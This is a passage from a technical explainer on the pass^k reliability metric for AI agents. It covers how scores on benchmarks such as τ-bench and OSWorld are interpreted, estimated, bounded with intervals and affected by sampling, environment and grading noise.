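The pass^8 score is the chance that eight customers in a row get what they need, if all eight have the same request. People often leave out that condition, which makes the description inaccurate.

Sierra included that condition in its announcement of the benchmark, although some later descriptions left it out. SiliconANGLE (2024), a technology news site, reported that the GPT-4o agent had a 25% chance of resolving a customer's problem, but the chance was 61% for one customer with a random retail request.

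*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials of one task. It calculates a pass^8 of 2.2% and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience, which would require all eight to bring that same task. The 2.2% is also an estimate from only ten runs. If the agent's true success rate p is 0.8, the chance of eight successes in eight runs is 17%.

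Now suppose that each of the eight customers brings a request drawn at random from the benchmark. Each draw is independent, and each succeeds with probability pass^1. The chance that all eight succeed is therefore (pass^1)^8, which is the floor for pass^8. The results for GPT-4o in retail are very different:

| Situation | Chance that every customer succeeds |
|---|---|
| One customer with a random request | 61% |
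| Eight customers who share one random request | just under 25% |
| Eight customers, each with their own random request | 2% |

An agent is more likely to succeed for all eight customers when they share a request than when each customer's request is drawn separately. If the shared request is easy, the agent will probably succeed all eight times, whereas eight separate draws are likely to include at least one hard request.

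Agents A and B from the earlier example both have a 1.7% chance of successfully serving eight random customers in a row, even though A's pass^8 score is 1.7% and B's is 60%. When a company receives a mixed stream of requests, the chance of an unbroken series of successes depends only on the single-run rate. A may fail any customer, while B fails only customers with certain requests, which the company could send to a person once it has identified them.

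The mix of requests also affects the score. τ-bench gives every task the same weight, while a real shop may get one request a thousand times as often as another. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* includes an example with two tasks, where one has p = 0.2 and makes up 75% of the requests, and the other has p = 0.8 and makes up the rest. The single-run rate is 35%, and pass^8 is 4.2%. With equal weights, they would be 50% and 8.4%.

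Even "the same request" is a simplification. When an evaluator reruns a τ-bench task, the simulated customer has the same account, order and instructions each time, and mainly the wording changes. Eight real customers who want to return something also have different orders and temperaments.

Agarwal and colleagues tested a support agent based on GPT-5.2 with four simulated customer personalities, running each combination of task and personality 16 times. When the task was to check whether a payment could be refunded, the single-run rate was between 88% and 94% depending on the personality, and pass^8 was between 23% and 50%. These differences come from one extra success in 16 runs, which is too little to establish that personality mattered. But a real difference of that size in the single-run rate would greatly change the chance that the agent succeeds with all of eight customers who make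 the same request.

### Errors within a single run

An agent may take dozens of steps in one run, and the chance of a mistake adds up over these steps too. Khanal and colleagues give the simplest model. If a run has T steps, each step fails independently with probability ε, and any failed step ruins the run, then

$$p = (1-\varepsilon)^T \approx e^{-\varepsilon T}$$

With a 1% error rate per step and 50 steps, the single-run success rate p is about 61%. This rate already includes the compounding of errors within a run, and pass^k then compounds it across runs. Eight successful runs of this task require 400 steps without a mistake, and the chance of that is 1.8%.

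In this model, p can also differ between tasks because some take more steps than others. Suppose the error rate is 1% per step everywhere, but half the tasks take 10 steps and half take 100. Then p is 90% on the short tasks and 37% on the long ones. The single-run rate is 64% and pass^8 is 22%, close to GPT-4o's retail figures. A similar gap can therefore arise even if the agent is equally reliable at every kind of step, though this doesn't show that the number of steps explains GPT-4o's figures.

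Real agents can also notice and repair mistakes, so a wrong step doesn't always ruin the run, and the simple formula can underestimate p. When Gupta deliberately made tools fail, one type of agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults.

Tran-Truong and Le model the steps in more detail, as a chain of states (such as planning or reading a tool's result) that ends in success or failure. Their "reliability decay curve" plots the chance of success within a given number of steps. Despite its name, the curve can't fall, because a higher step limit gives the agent more chances to finish. Its horizontal axis shows the number of steps, while that of the pass^k decay curve shows the number of runs.

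Zhao connects the two kinds of compounding through task length, measured as the time a person would need. If an agent fails at a constant rate λ per minute of human work, its success probability on a task of t minutes is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The chance of succeeding on both of two runs is $e^{-\lambda \cdot 2t}$, the same as the chance of succeeding once on a task twice as long. If failure rates vary between tasks, the two are still equal on average as long as the mix of rates is the same at every length. For example, pass^2 on 30-minute tasks would equal the single-run success rate on 60-minute tasks.

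Zhao tested this on data from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. For the typical model in the newer data set, pass^2 matched the single-run rate on tasks about 1.6 times as long, rather than twice as long. Agents may become more likely to fail as a run goes on, as would happen if early errors cause later ones, or the difficulty for the agent may grow faster than the time a person needs. Zhao concludes that these data can't separate the two explanations. The factor also depends on how METR obtained the human times. It was about 1.7 for tasks that people had been timed completing, and almost exactly 2 for tasks whose duration METR had only estimated.

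## Estimating pass^k from a limited number of runs

An evaluator can observe how many of an agent's runs on a task succeed, but not the agent's underlying success probability p. If each task has exactly k runs, the natural estimate of pass^k is the share of tasks on which every run succeeded. If each task has more than k runs, the standard estimator averages the results over every possible set of k runs. Using only one set would waste data and make the score depend on which runs were chosen.

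### Counting groups of runs

Suppose the agent succeeds c times in n runs of a task, with n at least k. The runs form $\binom{n}{k}$ different groups of k, and $\binom{c}{k}$ of these groups contain only successes. The estimate for the task is the share of groups that contain only successes:

$$\widehat{p^k} = \binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The estimate is zero if c is smaller than k. Sierra published this formula together with the metric. For a whole benchmark, the evaluator calculates the estimate for each task and averages the results.

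In the online shop example, the agent's four attempts at the return were success, success, failure, success. Three of the six possible pairs of attempts consist of two successes, so the estimate of $p^2$ for this task is 50%. The address change scores 100%, and the other two tasks score 0% because neither has two successes. The estimated pass^2 for the shop is the average of these four scores, 37.5%.

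The estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the whole evaluation equals the true value. If the runs are independent, all the runs in any given group of k succeed with probability $p^k$. The estimator is an average over such groups, so its expected value is also $p^k$. This holds even though the groups overlap, because the expected value of an average doesn't depend on how its parts are related.

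Runs within each group must still be independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* points out that runs can share a prompt template or cache state. More runs under the same conditions won't correct the estimate.

The evaluator also has to choose n, the number of runs per task, without looking at the results. If they add runs only to the tasks that just failed, or stop when the score looks good, the pass^k estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

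### The shortcut overestimates

The shortcut $(c/n)^k$, the formula in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, is too high on average. For a task with p = 0.5 and two runs, the true value of $p^2$ is 25%. Both runs succeed a quarter of the time, and both formulas then give 100%. Exactly one run succeeds half the time, and then the estimator gives 0% but the shortcut gives 25%. Both runs fail the remaining quarter of the time, and both formulas give 0%. The estimator therefore averages 25% and the shortcut 37.5%.

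Milletarì and Kundu, in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain the difference as one of drawing with or without replacement. The shortcut behaves as if the evaluator drew k of the recorded runs and put each back before drawing the next, so a single lucky success can be counted several times. This is Jensen's inequality again. The observed rate c/n varies randomly around p, and because the power function curves upward, overestimates of p raise the result more than underestimates lower it. For k = 2, the average excess is exactly p(1 − p)/n.

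Running each task more times reduces the bias, but adding tasks doesn't. If the success probabilities of a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its true pass^4 is 20%. However many tasks the benchmark has, the shortcut would give an average of about 28% with four runs per task and 23% with ten.

### Eight successes in ten runs

The two formulas can disagree widely on the same data. With eight successes in ten runs, k = 8 gives

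$$\binom{8}{8}\bigg/\binom{10}{8} = \frac{1}{45} \approx 2.2\%, \qquad 0.8^8 \approx 16.8\%$$

Agarwal and colleagues calculate the 2.2% correctly, but they are wrong to read it as the chance of eight good experiences in a row.

The 2.2% is the chance that eight runs picked from those ten recorded runs miss both failures. The chance of picking a success falls from 8/10 on the first pick to 7/9 on the second and 1/3 on the last, because each success removed lowers the share of successes among the runs that remain. If p is 0.8, each new customer has an 80% chance of success however many came before, because new customers aren't drawn from those ten runs.

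For the true chance to be 2.2%, p would have to be about 0.62. That is possible, but the data fit p = 0.8 better. An agent with p = 0.8 gets exactly eight successes in ten runs 30% of the time, compared with about 14% for an agent with p = 0.62.

An unbiased estimator can be this far off because it is right only on average. The table shows possible results from ten runs of a task with p = 0.8, for which the true chance of eight successes in a row is 16.8%.

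| Successes in ten runs | How often this happens | Estimator | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% | 6% or less |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43% |
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

With these settings, the estimator can only return 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, none of which is the true value. Its average is correct because occasional results of 100% offset many results near zero. The standard deviation is about 30 percentage points. The shortcut gives exactly the true value when there are eight successes, but its standard deviation is almost as large (29 points) and it is 12 points too high on average.

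Neither number is reliable for a single task. Over a hundred such tasks, the noise in the estimator's average falls to about 3 points, but the shortcut is still 12 points too high.

### The exact variance

Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of the estimator for a task with success probability p:

$$\text{Var} = \sum_{r=1}^{k} w_r\left(p^{2k-r}-p^{2k}\right), \qquad w_r = \binom{k}{r}\binom{n-k}{k-r}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

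The variance formula follows from how the groups of runs overlap. The estimator averages over these groups, so its variance depends on how strongly their results are correlated, and two groups' results are correlated only if they share runs.

Imagine choosing two groups of k runs at random, and suppose that they share r runs. Together they contain 2k − r different runs, so the chance that both groups contain only successes is $p^{2k-r}$. If they shared nothing, it would be $p^{2k}$. The bracket is the difference between the two, and the weight $w_r$ is the chance that two random groups share exactly r runs. (Any amount of overlap that can't occur has a weight of zero.)

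With n = 10 and k = 8, any two groups share at least six runs. The 45 groups are nearly copies of one another, so averaging over them barely reduces the noise. More runs help because they produce groups with less in common. For a task with p = 0.8, the formula gives these standard deviations, in percentage points:

| Runs (n) | pass^1 (true value 80%) | pass^4 (true value 41%) | pass^8 (true value 17%) |
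|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 31 | 37 |
| 10 | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| 20 | 9 | 19 | 18 |
| 40 | 6 | 13 | 11 |

Even 40 runs leave the pass^8 of a single task uncertain by two-thirds of its value.

In practice p is unknown, so the evaluator substitutes c/n. This fails when all the runs succeed or all fail, because the formula then gives a standard error of zero. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this result doesn't show that p is exactly 0 or 1.

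Milletarì and Kundu also cite two anonymous manuscripts on the same question, both submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference: *Are agent reliability rankings real?* and *Unbiased pass@k and pass^k evaluation with fewer rollouts*. They say that both manuscripts analyze the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of runs, but that neither traces how this uncertainty carries through to tasks and groups of tasks.

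### An interval for a single task

For one task, it is better to find an interval for p and then raise both ends to the power k. Since $p^k$ increases with p, the result is a valid interval for $p^k$.

The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating control policies for robots, lists the 95% Wilson interval for every possible result of ten trials. Eight successes give an interval of 0.49 to 0.94 for the success rate on a single run. Raising both ends to the eighth power puts the chance of eight successes in a row between about 0.3% and a little over 60%. Ten successes out of ten give 0.72 to 1, so the chance of eight in a row could still be as low as 7%.

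A Bayesian calculation comes closer to answering Agarwal and colleagues' question. *Don't Pass@k*, by Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, proposes starting with a prior distribution for the success probability and updating it with the observed runs. If the prior treats every success probability as equally likely, the chance that the next eight runs all succeed is 17% after eight successes in ten runs, and 58% after ten in ten. These figures depend on the prior, and would be higher if the evaluator had good reason to expect a strong agent.

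### Few runs and few tasks

A benchmark score also has error that more runs cannot remove. The benchmark contains only some of the tasks an agent might face, and a different selection would have given a different score.

Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources. For the average success rate over M tasks with n runs each, the squared standard error is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{M} + \frac{\text{mean of } p(1-p)}{Mn}$$

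The left-hand term comes from the selection of tasks and doesn't contain n. The right-hand term comes from chance within the runs and shrinks as n grows.

One simulation used 20 tasks with 20 runs each and gave each task a random success probability between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 0.073. Treating all 400 runs as independent, regardless of task, gives a standard error of 0.025, about a third of the correct value. That would be about right for 400 different tasks with one run each. As the number of runs per task rose to 100, the incorrect standard error kept shrinking, while the correct one leveled off.

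The same split holds for pass^k, with the spread of $p^k$ between tasks in one term and the variance of the estimator in the other. There is also a quick upper limit. Each task's estimate lies between 0 and 1, so if the benchmark's pass^k is m, the standard error is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{M}}$$

GPT-4o's pass^8 was just under 25% on 115 retail tasks, so its standard error is at most about 4 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore extends at most about 8 points in each direction, however many runs Sierra used. For the same score on the 50 airline tasks, the interval would extend at most about 12 points in each direction.

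Whether to count the selection of tasks as a source of error depends on the question. A developer who wants to know whether a new version does better on these same 115 tasks can leave it out, and enough runs will show whether it does. A company that wants to know how the agent will handle its own customers needs to include it. Even then, the formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of what customers ask, which is true of few benchmarks.

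Evaluators usually calculate a 95% confidence interval for pass^k with a cluster bootstrap. A program draws M tasks at random, with replacement, from the benchmark's M tasks, keeps all the runs of each task it draws, and calculates pass^k. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

A bootstrap that resamples individual runs instead of tasks gives an interval that is too narrow, because runs of the same task are correlated. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office assistants, this correlation was 0.48. With five runs per task, the correct standard error is then about 1.7 times the one that ignores the correlation. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which reports pass^k for k from 1 to 5 on 15 tasks, found a factor of about 1.5. The bootstrap is only approximate with so few tasks, so the paper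 presents its intervals as descriptions of those 15 tasks.

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the program should draw the same tasks for both and calculate the difference between their scores for each draw. A draw with many hard tasks then lowers both scores, and most of that effect cancels out in the difference, so the interval for the difference is usually narrower than the two separate intervals suggest.

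Many published differences are small compared with these errors. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* warns that reported improvements of 2 to 3 percentage points may be noise, and recommends calculating beforehand how many runs are needed to detect the expected improvement. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, each run at least five times. A LessWrong post, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, found that the gap between neighboring agents in its rankings was too small to distinguish from chance in 24 of 25 pairs.

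An evaluator can also measure the noise by repeating an evaluation without changing anything. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) ran τ²-bench's retail tasks twice, three days apart. The success rate was the same both times, but the interval for the difference ran from −7 to +7 points. All these results are for single-run success rates, and pass^k is noisier on tasks that an agent usually completes.

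### What repeated runs cost

In 2024, each retail run cost Sierra $0.38 for the agent (GPT-4o) and $0.23 for the simulated customer (GPT-4), or $0.61 in total. At that price, running all 115 tasks once costs about $70, and running them eight times costs about $560. Sierra reports a cost of around $200 for one run per task, which doesn't match its per-run prices but would match three runs per task.

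Short customer-service conversations are still cheap. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports an average cost of $0.44 per run on the Princeton leaderboard's airline tasks, with a range from $0.01 to $3.61. Command-line tasks cost somewhat more. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) reports a cost of about $115 for 156 runs on some of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The median cost per run varied from $0.44 to $2.47 between models, and the model with the lowest cost per run had the highest price per token, so token prices are a poor guide to what a run will cost.

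Long tasks can be expensive to repeat. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a run of one task takes 94 minutes and costs $48 on average. Running all 77 tasks once costs about $285 with Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 and about $30,600 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Estimating pass^8 for GPT-6 Astra would cost at least eight times as much, or roughly $245,000.

### More tasks or more runs

With a fixed budget, every extra run of one task is a run that another task doesn't get. Suppose an evaluator can afford 400 runs and wants to estimate pass^4. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true value is 20%, and the formulas above give these standard errors in percentage points:

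| Tasks × runs | For these tasks only | For all tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 50 × 8 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 20 × 20 | 2.4 | 6.4 |

To learn about tasks of this kind in general, the evaluator should use as many tasks as possible and run each only k times. Extra runs per task are worthwhile if the benchmark has no more tasks, or if someone needs to know which tasks are unreliable.

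The number of tasks needed also depends on the benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) used published results to test how many tasks it takes to match the full benchmark's verdicts when comparing two agents. When any lead counted, however small, a quarter of τ-bench's tasks was enough, but SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, needed 90%. A verdict that matches the full benchmark's can still be wrong, because the full benchmark is also only a sample.

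If the evaluator needs only pass^k, there is a simple way to save money. Once a run of a task has failed, the task can't have k successes in k runs, so the remaining runs are unnecessary. The expected number of runs per task is then

$$1 + \text{pass}^1 + \text{pass}^2 + \dots + \text{pass}^{k-1}$$

Under the beta distribution that matches GPT-4o's retail figures, stopping each task at its first failure takes an average of 3.7 runs per task instead of eight. The estimate of pass^8 is exactly as precise as with all eight runs. The evaluator can also estimate pass^k for smaller k, because the data show whether each task's first two, three or four runs all succeeded, but loses pass@k and most of the precision in pass^1.

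Other methods give more runs to the tasks where they help most. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of every task ended alike, one run per task would give the same average as all five, but an evaluator can't tell whether they do from one run per task, so part of the budget has to go to repeats. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a method that learns during the evaluation which tasks vary most and gives them more runs. This reduced the variance of the average score by 13% to 34% compared with giving every task the same number of runs.

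Both methods aim at the average score, and pass^k needs a different allocation. Extra runs improve an average most when they go to tasks with p near 0.5. For pass^8, the estimate is noisiest at about p = 0.94 when n is large, so the extra runs should go to tasks that the agent nearly always completes. Milletarì and Kundu leave how to allocate a budget to future work, but they do show how extra runs affect the estimate of the average success rate. They drew random subsets of different sizes from up to 40 recorded runs of each task and recalculated the average and its interval. Extra runs brought diminishing returns. Milletarì and Kundu also warn that such intervals can be too narrow when there are few tasks.

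Evaluators should choose k based on how the agent will be used, within what the budget allows. The estimator only works for k up to n, so calculating pass^8 from four runs per task means extrapolating, which requires an assumption about the spread of p. At k = n the estimate is valid but at its noisiest. With eight runs per task on a small benchmark, an evaluator may learn more from pass^4 if the interval for pass^8 is too wide to be useful.

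### What to state with the score

To interpret a pass^k score, a reader needs k, n, the estimator, the number of tasks and an interval. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports all of these. It uses 97 tasks with four runs each, the unbiased estimator, and intervals computed from 10,000 resamples of whole tasks. It also notes that at k = n the estimator records only whether every run of a task succeeded. The paper publishes its run data and random seed so others can reproduce the figures.

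All this fits in a single line, such as "pass^4 = 41% (95% interval 33–49%, resampling tasks; 97 tasks, 8 runs each, unbiased estimator)" (an invented example). A table showing each task's number of successes is better still, because readers can use it to compare two agents task by task.

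## Where differences between runs come from

An agent's success probability on a task depends partly on what the evaluator lets vary between runs. The task and the agent's tools stay the same, but the agent's wording, the simulated user's replies, the timing of the environment and the hardware the provider runs the model on can all change. pass^k counts failures from all these sources alike, so a low score doesn't by itself show that the agent is erratic.

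### The model's own randomness

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a score z and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is the temperature. If the only two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. At T = 0 it should always pick the most likely token, though *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) says this holds "at least theoretically".

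The same prompt can produce different text even at temperature 0. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. The difference rarely matters, but if the two most likely tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and the agent then continues from different text.

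*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured such shifts on several types of processor and with different numbers of simultaneous requests. They were negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent's behavior is therefore most likely to differ between runs at steps where the model gives substantial probability to more than one option, such as a choice between two plausible tools.

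The average success rate can hide this variation. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5, which doesn't let users set the temperature, three times on 43 software requirements. The overall success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements.

It's fair to count failures caused by sampling against the agent, because customers face the same randomness. It's also fair to count failures caused by the variation that remains at temperature 0, even if the developer can do little about it.

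### The user, the environment and the provider

In τ-bench, the simulated customer runs at temperature 1, so its wording varies between runs, and a good agent should cope with that. The agent isn't responsible when the simulated customer makes a mistake that rules out success. Reviewers of τ²-bench found such mistakes in 12% of retail conversations. If every retail task had this 12% risk on each run, a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of 36%. Its pass^8 would be higher if the mistakes were concentrated in a few tasks.

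Environments vary when the evaluator can't restore them completely. An evaluator can reset τ-bench's database but not the public web. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) describes a task in which the agent has to copy a researcher's citation figures from Google Scholar into a spreadsheet. Search errors, login pages and bot checks can all interrupt the task. An agent should be able to handle a slow page, but some of these obstacles would stop any agent.

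The provider can also cause failures by timing out under heavy load or by replacing the model during an evaluation. A company choosing a service should count these failures because its customers will experience them, but a researcher comparing two models should leave them out, since an overloaded server could otherwise determine the ranking.

### Removing the causes one at a time

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested how much several of these sources matter, using 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer, for example to edit a slide or change a system setting. GPT-5, in a harness called Agent S3, succeeded in at least one of ten runs on about 78% of the tasks, but in all ten on only about 36%. On about 42% of the tasks, therefore, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

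Most of their comparisons use three runs per task in each setting, and two statistical tests that compare the same tasks before and after a change. For McNemar's test, a task counts as reliable if all three runs succeed. If b tasks become reliable after the change and c tasks stop being reliable, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If 40 tasks become reliable and 20 stop being reliable, the statistic is 6.7, which is significant. If 120 become reliable and 100 stop, the net gain is also 20 tasks, but the statistic is only 1.8. When that many tasks change in both directions, chance could easily produce the gain. With three runs per task, the change in pass^3 is the net gain divided by the number of tasks.

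The Wilcoxon signed-rank test counts a task that goes from one success to two, which McNemar's test ignores. It ranks tasks by how much their number of successes changed and checks whether the gains outweigh the losses. The average change, Δc, is three times the change in pass^1.

**Sampling.** The researchers ran this experiment on three smaller models. In the deterministic setting, they used a temperature of 0 and software whose results don't depend on which other requests the server is handling. In another setting, they also had the model write a plan once and follow it in every run. An asterisk marks a significant change from the normal setting.

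| Agent | Setting | pass^1 | pass^3 | b − c | Δc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Normal | 32.9% | 22.2% | | |
| | Deterministic | 29.3% | 16.6% | −20* | −0.108* |
| | Deterministic, fixed plan | 31.3% | 21.9% | −1 | −0.047 |
| OpenCUA | Normal | 22.6% | 12.5% | | |
| | Deterministic | 25.9% | 18.0% | +20* | +0.097* |
| | Deterministic, fixed plan | 26.2% | 18.8% | +23* | +0.108* |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Normal | 25.3% | 15.2% | | |
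| | Deterministic | 29.0% | 20.5% | +19* | +0.111* |
| | Deterministic, fixed plan | 26.4% | 16.9% | +14* | 0 |

Without sampling, two models became more reliable and one became less so. Pass^3 was still 8 to 13 percentage points lower than pass^1, compared with 10 or 11 points in the normal setting. If the model and the desktop had both been deterministic, every run of a task would have ended the same way and the two scores would have been equal. Much of the variation therefore probably came from outside the model, for instance from a screenshot taken just before a window finished loading.

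The last row of the table is doubtful. A net gain of 14 tasks would raise pass^3 by almost 4 points, but the reported rise is 1.7.

**Appearance and instructions.** The other experiments used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. The table gives pass^3, with b − c in brackets. The baseline is the clarified instructions for the two rows with plans, and the original tasks for the other rows.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
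|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Different-looking desktop | 41.6% (−10) | 55.7% (−20*) | 35.5% (−1) |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% (+48*) | 67.3% (+22*) | 38.2% (+9) |
| Retries without explanation | 55.7% (+41*) | 66.8% (+20*) | 49.6% (+50*) |
| Retries with feedback | 63.2% (+68*) | 70.6% (+34*) | 63.4% (+100*) |
| Clarified, plan from earlier runs | 61.8% (+15) | 63.2% (−15*) | 43.5% (+19*) |
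| Clarified, plan revised once | 65.1% (+27*) | 66.2% (−4) | 42.4% (+15) |

To change the desktop's appearance, the researchers kept one of the original runs and added two with a different cursor size, dock position, icon set and time zone. One of the two also had a different wallpaper. Only Claude's decline was significant, and it was significant in both tests. Such failures are flaws in the agent, because real users' desktops look different too.

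To clarify the instructions, the researchers gave GPT-5 the grading code and had it rewrite each task to state what the grader requires. They then corrected 25 of the rewritten tasks by hand, because the new wording made 20 of them impossible and revealed too much in the other five.

Clarifying the instructions raised GPT-5's pass^3 by 12.2 points and its pass^1 by 10.5, so much of the gain probably came from tasks that GPT-5 had failed on every run. In one task, the original instruction was to give the addresses of five self-service machines, but the grader accepts exactly three. Agents failed all three runs until the instruction was changed to specify three addresses. Claude's pass^3 rose by 6.1 points and its pass^1 by only 2.9, as would happen if unclear instructions had made some runs fail and others succeed. Kimi's improvement was significant only under the Wilcoxon test.

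These gains may overstate the effect of ambiguity, because some rewritten tasks were also easier. The clarified Google Scholar task, for example, includes a link to the right profile, so the agent no longer has to search for it.

In the retry settings, an agent that failed could try again up to five times. In one version it was told only that it had failed, and in the other a simulated user explained what was wrong. The pass^3 figures from these settings aren't comparable with the rest, because each "run" can contain up to six attempts and the agent is told when it has failed. For GPT-5 and Claude, clear instructions alone worked about as well as retries without explanation, but for Kimi those retries worked much better.

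The feedback also exposed faulty graders. One task asks the agent to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". Claude did so, but the grader checked a different setting, which controls how long the computer waits before it counts as inactive. Claude passed only after the simulated user told it which setting the grader checked.

The researchers also had a language model compare successful and failed runs of a task, then write advice and a plan for the next runs. GPT-5 and Kimi improved, but Claude got worse before recovering most of the loss. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect the language model missed much of what Claude did because Claude often works by running code, whose effects are hard to see on the screen.

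They conclude that variation in strategy is a major cause of unreliability, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of clarification. A plan based on earlier runs contains information about how to pass the task, so it could help even if changes of plan had never caused a failure. The fixed plans in the sampling experiment added no such information. With them, Qwen returned to about its normal score. Compared with deterministic decoding alone, OpenCUA did little better and UI-TARS did worse.

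The study applies both tests to each of its 24 comparisons. With 48 tests at the 5% level, two or three would be significant by chance even if no change had any effect. Chance could explain some of the smaller results, such as Claude's loss of 15 tasks, but is unlikely to explain GPT-5's gain of 48 tasks from clearer instructions.

### How grading errors compound

Suppose a grader wrongly fails 2% of correct runs, independently each time. A perfect agent then has a pass^1 of 98%, but its pass^8 is $0.98^8$, or 85%. If instead 2% of the tasks are faulty and every run on them fails, the agent scores 98% at every k.

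| k | 2% of correct runs fail at random | 2% of tasks always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 4 | 92% | 98% |
| 8 | 85% | 98% |
| 32 | 52% | 98% |

A program that checks a database usually makes the same mistake whenever the final state is the same, so its errors tend to follow the pattern on the right. A language model used as a judge, as in the benchmark ShellBench, can give different verdicts on similar runs, which makes the pattern on the left more likely.

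If the judge wrongly fails correct runs at a constant rate r, never passes a failed run, and makes its errors independently, then

$$\text{measured pass}^k = (1-r)^k \times \text{true pass}^k$$

If the grader wrongly rejects 2% of successful runs (r = 2%), a measured pass^8 of 40% corresponds to a true score of 47%. Estimating r well enough to make this correction takes many hand-checked runs. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 judged plans for stacking blocks and rejected one of 55 valid plans. That rate is close to 2%, but its 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.3% to almost 10%. At those limits, a perfect agent's measured pass^8 would be 97% or 45%.

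The judge in that test erred far more often in the other direction, accepting 38 of 45 invalid plans. An agent that produces a valid plan 55% of the time on one problem would have a 0.8% chance of producing eight valid plans in a row. A judge with those error rates would accept 92% of the agent's plans, giving a measured pass^8 of about 51%, so a lenient judge can make an unreliable agent look fairly dependable.

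Rerunning the judge on the same transcript shows whether its verdict is stable, but not whether it is right. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, makes the same distinction between consistency and correctness. Measuring the judge's error rates requires comparing its verdicts with trusted ones, such as those of careful human reviewers.

### What independent runs require

If an agent has a fixed probability of success on a task, its runs are independent when the result of one doesn't change the chances of success on the others. Anything that affects several runs of the same task at once breaks this condition and can change pass^k substantially.

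An agent that never makes a mistake will still fail some runs if it depends on a service that is down 5% of the time. If the evaluator runs each task on eight different days, the agent's pass^8 is 66%. If the evaluator starts all eight runs of a task at the same moment, either all of them hit an outage or none do, and pass^8 is 95%. The single-run success rate is 95% in both cases. For a company whose customers call on different days, 66% is the relevant figure.

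Caches can have a similar effect. If the harness stores the model's replies and returns them whenever it sees an identical prompt, eight runs may be one run copied eight times. An agent with p = 0.5 would then appear to pass all eight runs half the time, when its chance of doing so in independent runs is 0.4%. If the harness doesn't fully reset the database between runs, the customer's new address may remain from an earlier run, and a later run can succeed without the agent changing anything.

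Memory carried over from one run to the next can lower the score instead. Suppose an agent keeps notes, so that it has a 50% chance of success on its first run of a task and a 90% chance on each of the next seven. Its average success rate is 85%. With a constant 85% chance, it would succeed in all eight runs 27% of the time, but here it does so only $0.5 \times 0.9^7$, or 24%, of the time. That is below the floor that applies when every run of a task has the same success probability. Calling either number this agent's pass^8 would be misleading, because its notes have changed the agent by the eighth run.

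An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by restoring the whole environment, clearing the agent's memory and spreading the runs of each task over time. They should also decide beforehand which technical errors justify repeating a run. If they review only the failed runs and repeat those that seem to be the provider's fault, they will probably give the agent a second chance at some tasks it failed through its own mistakes.

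### Repeating a task and changing it

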